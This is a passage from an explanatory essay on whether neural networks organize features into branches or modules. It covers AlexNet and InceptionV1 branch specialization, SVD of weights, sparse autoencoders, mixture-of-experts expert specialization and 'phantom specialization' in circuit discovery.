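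Their argument concerns *sharpness*, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution. If the sharpness is $\lambda$ and the step size is $\eta$, each step multiplies a small deviation along the steepest direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. When $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. For a feature spread over $H$ paths, the sharpness is

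$$\lambda=L\sum_{h=1}^{H}s_h^{\,2-2/L}$$

The sharpness is $L\,S^{2-2/L}$ if one path carries everything, and $H^{2/L-1}$ times that if all $H$ paths carry equal shares. For two paths of 20 layers, the factor is $2^{-0.9}$, or about 0.54, so with $S=1$ the sharpness falls from 20 to about 10.7. A step size between 0.1 and about 0.19 is therefore too large for the one-path solution but small enough for the shared one.

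When Kim and Lee simulated training with steps in this range, one path dominated at first, as the small-step theory predicts. Then the error began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved strength to the other path until the solution was flat enough to be stable. The same happened in a small nonlinear network with two three-layer paths.

AlexNet divided colour from edges in every run, so its branches evidently didn't end up sharing everything. Its training steps may have been too small for rebalancing, particularly as Krizhevsky and colleagues cut the step size three times. Alternatively, the linear model may leave out something that maintains the division. Nobody seems to have tested this by training branched image classifiers at a range of step sizes and recording which branch each feature forms in.

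The model has no convolutions, and its analysis assumes very wide layers, unlike the 16-channel bottleneck in InceptionV1. More importantly, it treats every feature as independent, so which path ends up with a feature for red has no influence on which path ends up with the feature for blue. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice point out that different features need not end up in different paths. The theory can explain why one branch ends up with most of a feature, but not why all nine black-and-white detectors should be in the same branch. The feedback loop offers a reason, because related features can share early inputs, but no one has yet derived this effect or measured it in a trained network.

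### The comparison with brains

Voss and colleagues compare the split in AlexNet to the stripes of tissue in V2, an area of the primate visual cortex. Some stripes are sensitive to orientation or brightness, and others are rich in colour-selective cells. Voss and colleagues credit the comparison to Patrick Mineault and are unsure how meaningful it is.

In their comment on the article, Nolan and Hawes discuss a larger division, between the brain's ventral visual stream, which identifies objects, and its dorsal stream, which represents where they are. They write that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanisms to specialize. The networks specialized without branch-specific rules, which suggests that separating the pathways could be the critical step. AlexNet supports this better than InceptionV1 does, because InceptionV1's designers gave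 each branch its own filter size. But even in AlexNet the colour filters could end up on either GPU, whereas the ventral stream identifies objects in everyone. Something in the brain must determine which pathway does which job, and Li and Deza's results with mismatched branches suggest that a modest difference in design could be enough.

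## Can large-scale organization make big networks understandable?

Two years after the Distill articles, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* gave a reason to hope that large-scale organization could make big networks understandable. The number of possible combinations of activations in a layer grows exponentially with the layer's size, so nobody can go through them all. Features help because people can study them one at a time, but if there are too many features, people need larger structures that they can study in the same way. If the features are organized into such structures, a person could learn the organization and look up the details when needed, much as people use a large database.

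He cited branch specialization as one sign that such organization exists, and he mentioned weight banding as another example of large-scale structure. He described everything in the essay as "extremely speculative". He also mentioned having AI systems interpret large models as a different approach, but he worried about trusting one AI to audit another.

For the organization to help, four things have to be true:

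1. Related features connect more strongly to each other than to unrelated ones, even in a network without branches.
2. Superposition hides this grouping, and undoing the superposition reveals it.
3. Language models have the grouping too.
4. A map of the groups makes analysis cheaper without making it wrong.

### Grouping without branches

Olah thought branches alone were an unsatisfying answer, because they organize features only in networks that have them. He put more hope in a small experiment near the end of *Branch Specialization*. It tests the hypothesis that networks without branches already contain the same grouping, in this case a colour group and an edge group with weak connections between them. Voss and colleagues took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which has no branches there. They dropped the signs, so that positive and negative connections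 counted alike, and applied *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$|W|=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $u_k$ has one number for every neuron in one layer, each $v_k$ has one for every neuron in the other, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much of the matrix the pattern accounts for. Neurons with similar numbers tend to connect to the same partners. In InceptionV1, the leading pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next one seemed to follow frequency (how fine the detail is). Colour also came first in a version of the network trained on Places.

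A small example shows what to watch for. Let two groups of two neurons have weights of 1 within a group and 0.1 between groups:

$$|W|=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0.1&0.1\\1&1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&1&1\\0.1&0.1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest singular value is 2.2, and its vector is $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, which is the same for every neuron and so doesn't distinguish the groups. The next value is 1.8, and its vector, $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, separates them. If we *centre* the matrix by subtracting the average weight of 0.55 from every entry, the uniform pattern disappears and the grouping comes first. The article doesn't specify whether the team centred the weights, but perhaps they did, since its credits call the method "weight PCA" and principal component analysis normally includes centring.

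The leading vector can also separate neurons that differ only in the overall size of their weights, and centring doesn't prevent this. Suppose two neurons have a weight of 1 to every neuron in the next layer and two others have a weight of 0.1 to every neuron. The leading vector separates the two pairs, with or without centring, even though both pairs spread their connections in the same way. So if colour filters have weaker or stronger weights overall than other filters, the leading vector could separate them from the others even if the neurons don't form groups.

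The four-branch network described earlier is better evidence because it tested a prediction. If frequency is the next pattern after colour, a layer with more than two branches should also divide by frequency, and the network's first layer roughly did. But this was a single small network, and specialization is easiest to see in the first layer.

Voss and colleagues also pointed to two earlier searches for modular structure. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained masks over a network's weights to find which weights a given function needs. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and colleagues divided neurons into groups and measured the connection weight between groups. Every network trained on pictures of clothing divided more cleanly than all 320 shuffled versions of its weights, but only one in ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,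 did. They still called the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), reports that trained networks are often easier to divide than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

These scores describe groups of neurons with dense internal connections. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) points out that such a group differs from an engineer's idea of a module, which is a part with its own function.

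### Does undoing superposition reveal the groups?

Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, so a network should pack unrelated features onto the same neurons. Olah expected this to scramble any grouping, and thought it was probably why branch specialization fades in later layers. He wrote that the structure should be discoverable once the superposition is undone.

Gorton's sparse autoencoders allow a partial check. She first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch, and trained separate autoencoders on single branches to save computation. When she trained one on the whole of mixed3b, she found that this assumption was wrong. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight on neurons in the 5×5 branch, some features had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated,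 which agrees with the original count of neurons. In this layer, then, undoing superposition made the boundary between branches look less sharp. In a preliminary run on mixed5b, near the end of the network, a few features were very concentrated but most were more spread out.

Bozoukov studied the layers in between. He found many animal features in the 5×5 branches of mixed4b to mixed4e, and colour features in a 1×1 branch of mixed4d. He also traced a chain through three 5×5 branches, from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through animal faces in mixed4c, to dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. Olah's hope depends on connections like these between related features, but one example doesn't show how common they are.

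Bozoukov reports that the mixed4c feature has about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch, and that animal features in mixed4d have between 40% and 60%. The branch contains 64 of 512 neurons in mixed4c and 64 of 528 in mixed4d, or about 12% of each layer, so 40% is more than three times the branch's share of neurons. But he doesn't specify the norm. If it is the ordinary Euclidean length, a feature that weights all $n$ neurons equally has a share of $\sqrt{m/n}$ in a branch of $m$ neurons, which for mixed4c is $\sqrt{64/512}\approx 35\%$. A share of 40% would then be barely above an even spread, while 60% would still be well above it. Gorton's 80% is well above an even spread in mixed3b by either measure, since that would give 20% by neuron count or 45% by Euclidean length.

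Both measured where features sit among branches. Nobody seems to have repeated the SVD experiment with autoencoder features instead of neurons, which would test Olah's expectation much more directly.

### Functions that share every neuron

A division of labour can be hard to see even without superposition. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two neurons, $h_1+h_2$, and another on their difference, $h_1-h_2$. Silencing either neuron damages both tasks. But if you rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis carries the sum and the other the difference. You can then remove either task without affecting the other. The modules here are subspaces, meaning sets of directions in activation space, and each one involves both neurons.

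Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such subspaces in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They trained the networks on 11 simple tasks and picked two that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They learned a linear map that divides the activations into a part for each task and a remainder. To test the division, they set one task's part to zero at every time step, mapped the activations back, and measured performance on both tasks. Their score is high if removing each part lowers performance on its own task but not on the other.

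| Activation function | Groups of neurons | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| tanh (squeezes values to between −1 and 1) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The general linear map also allows directions that aren't perpendicular. In the tanh networks, a search for a better assignment of neurons to tasks reached only 0.08, so the division doesn't show up in single neurons. Someone who looked only for specialized neurons would have concluded that these networks aren't modular.

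Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained image networks, for a picture's content versus its artistic style, and in language models, for grammar versus meaning. In these models, they checked which examples lie close together in each subspace but didn't test the effect of removing anything. The ResNet family was an exception, with weak results for style.

For Olah's purposes, the main limitation is that the researchers chose both functions in advance. The method can confirm that grammar and meaning are separable, but it can't list a network's parts. So far, it also handles only two functions at a time and leaves a remainder whose role is unclear.

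### Language models

The best sign of large-scale grouping in language models comes from autoencoder features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, and grouped those that tended to be active in the same stretches of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Features for code and mathematics formed one group and features for ordinary English another. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's group from its direction far better than chance.

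This suggests that superposition scatters related features less thoroughly than one might fear. The autoencoder could account for some of the effect, though, since splitting one feature into several would produce neighbours that are active together. Olah's argument is also about strong connections, which are not the same as nearby directions.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) looks at connections. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these directions carry meaningful content only in a band of layers that begins about a third of the way through and ends shortly before the output. Typically around 25 are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in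 activations. But they have unusually broad connections. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies them roughly ten times as much as random directions, while it amplifies the outputs of single neurons about as much as random directions.

This model has structure at the scale of whole layers, but that structure is a shared channel that many circuits read from and write to, which is almost the opposite of a branch. The researchers found "no obviously separable input processors" and give no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of self-contained modules. They weren't looking for modules, so this is weak evidence against modules. Still, a channel with such wide connections would make it harder to study any one part alone.

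Some language models have something close to branches. A *mixture-of-experts* layer replaces one large block with many small networks called experts, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. Like branches, the experts work separately until the layer adds up their outputs, but most of them are inactive for any given token.

If experts specialized the way the 5×5 branch did, each might have a clear subject. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested this in two models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 autoencoder features that best predict when the router picks it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single narrow subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while features scattered at random would fall into $50(1-0.98^{20})\approx 16.6$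 clusters on average. The averages for the two models were 11.3 and 10.8. One expert responded to herbs and spices as well as C preprocessor directives.

Lasy and colleagues explain this by the logic of superposition. Text about C rarely mentions spices, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Training also rewards the router for keeping all experts about equally busy, which can push tokens on one subject towards different experts. Their comparison tests the simpler view a bit too strictly, because each of the 50 clusters is a very narrow subject and an expert for programming in general could cover several. But the averages are closer to random than to one, and the pairings they describe are hard to group under any broader subject.

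A study from the following month is more encouraging. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders on the *output* of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If expert $j$ produces the vector $u_j$ and the router gives it weight $g_j$, the strength of an active feature $i$ is

$$f_i=b_i+\sum_j g_j\,(w_i\cdot u_j)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the autoencoder. Each feature's strength thus splits exactly into contributions from the experts. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the positive contributions on average. In layer 30, 62% of features had exactly one dominating expert and another 23% had two. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% among features from the other experts. Another expert had two themes, algorithms and physical fitness.

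The difference between these results can partly be explained by what each study measured. Lasy and colleagues asked what leads the router to pick an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues asked what the expert then contributes. The Qwen model also has 128 experts per layer, against 32 and 64 in the other two, so each can cover a narrower subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and report that the neurons inside them respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models. They also report high scores for their descriptions of experts, but Lasy and colleagues got much lower scores under a stricter test. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, since a description that always predicts "active" would score 0.67 on the original test and 0.26 on the stricter one.

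In all three studies, language models wrote the descriptions and judged how well they fit. The search for large-scale structure therefore already uses Olah's alternative route, and his worry about trusting it applies here too. On a small sample, Lasy and colleagues found that their automated judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

### Whether a map would be cheaper and still correct

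If someone did find 100 groups of equal size, studying only the connections within groups would let you skip 99% of all pairs of features. This is safe only if the skipped connections don't matter, and weak connections can add up. In the 4×4 example, each neuron in the second layer has a total weight of 2 from its own group and 0.2 from the other. With 100 such groups, it would have 2 from its own and 19.8 from the rest. Most features are inactive at any one time, so the actual input from other groups would usually be much smaller, but someone would have to measure it.

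A map can also show divisions that make no difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a language model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later reads A B C again, and has to predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they used an automated method that deleted connections between a model's components as long as the output barely changed, and the connections that remained formed the circuit. Three runs per condition in each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

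In every model, two circuits for the same band shared slightly more connections than two circuits for different bands. In the largest model, only 15% of all the connections found appeared in all five conditions. One might conclude that the model handles rare and common words with partly separate circuits.

But the connections unique to one band also helped on the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core that all conditions share, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this *phantom specialization*. A model often has several routes that would work equally well, and small differences in the input can affect which one the method keeps.

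The team also trained small models on a task with two different rules. Directly removing components confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the same tests detected that difference, so they could have found one in the main experiment too. The main result covers only connections between whole components, so it leaves open whether features inside a component specialize by word frequency. The tests would also have missed an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points.

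None of this counts against the colour and edge branches in AlexNet, whose filters visibly respond to different things. It matters more for groups identified from connections alone, as in the SVD experiment. To show that two such groups do different jobs, you would have to remove each one and check that different abilities suffer, or swap them between tasks.

The level of detail also affects how good a map looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits with only the connections their method had selected, and also with every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. The looser test, which is closer to how most studies evaluate circuits, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A map made of large parts lends itself to the looser test, so it could seem to explain a model's behaviour while leaving out many of the connections that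 produce it.
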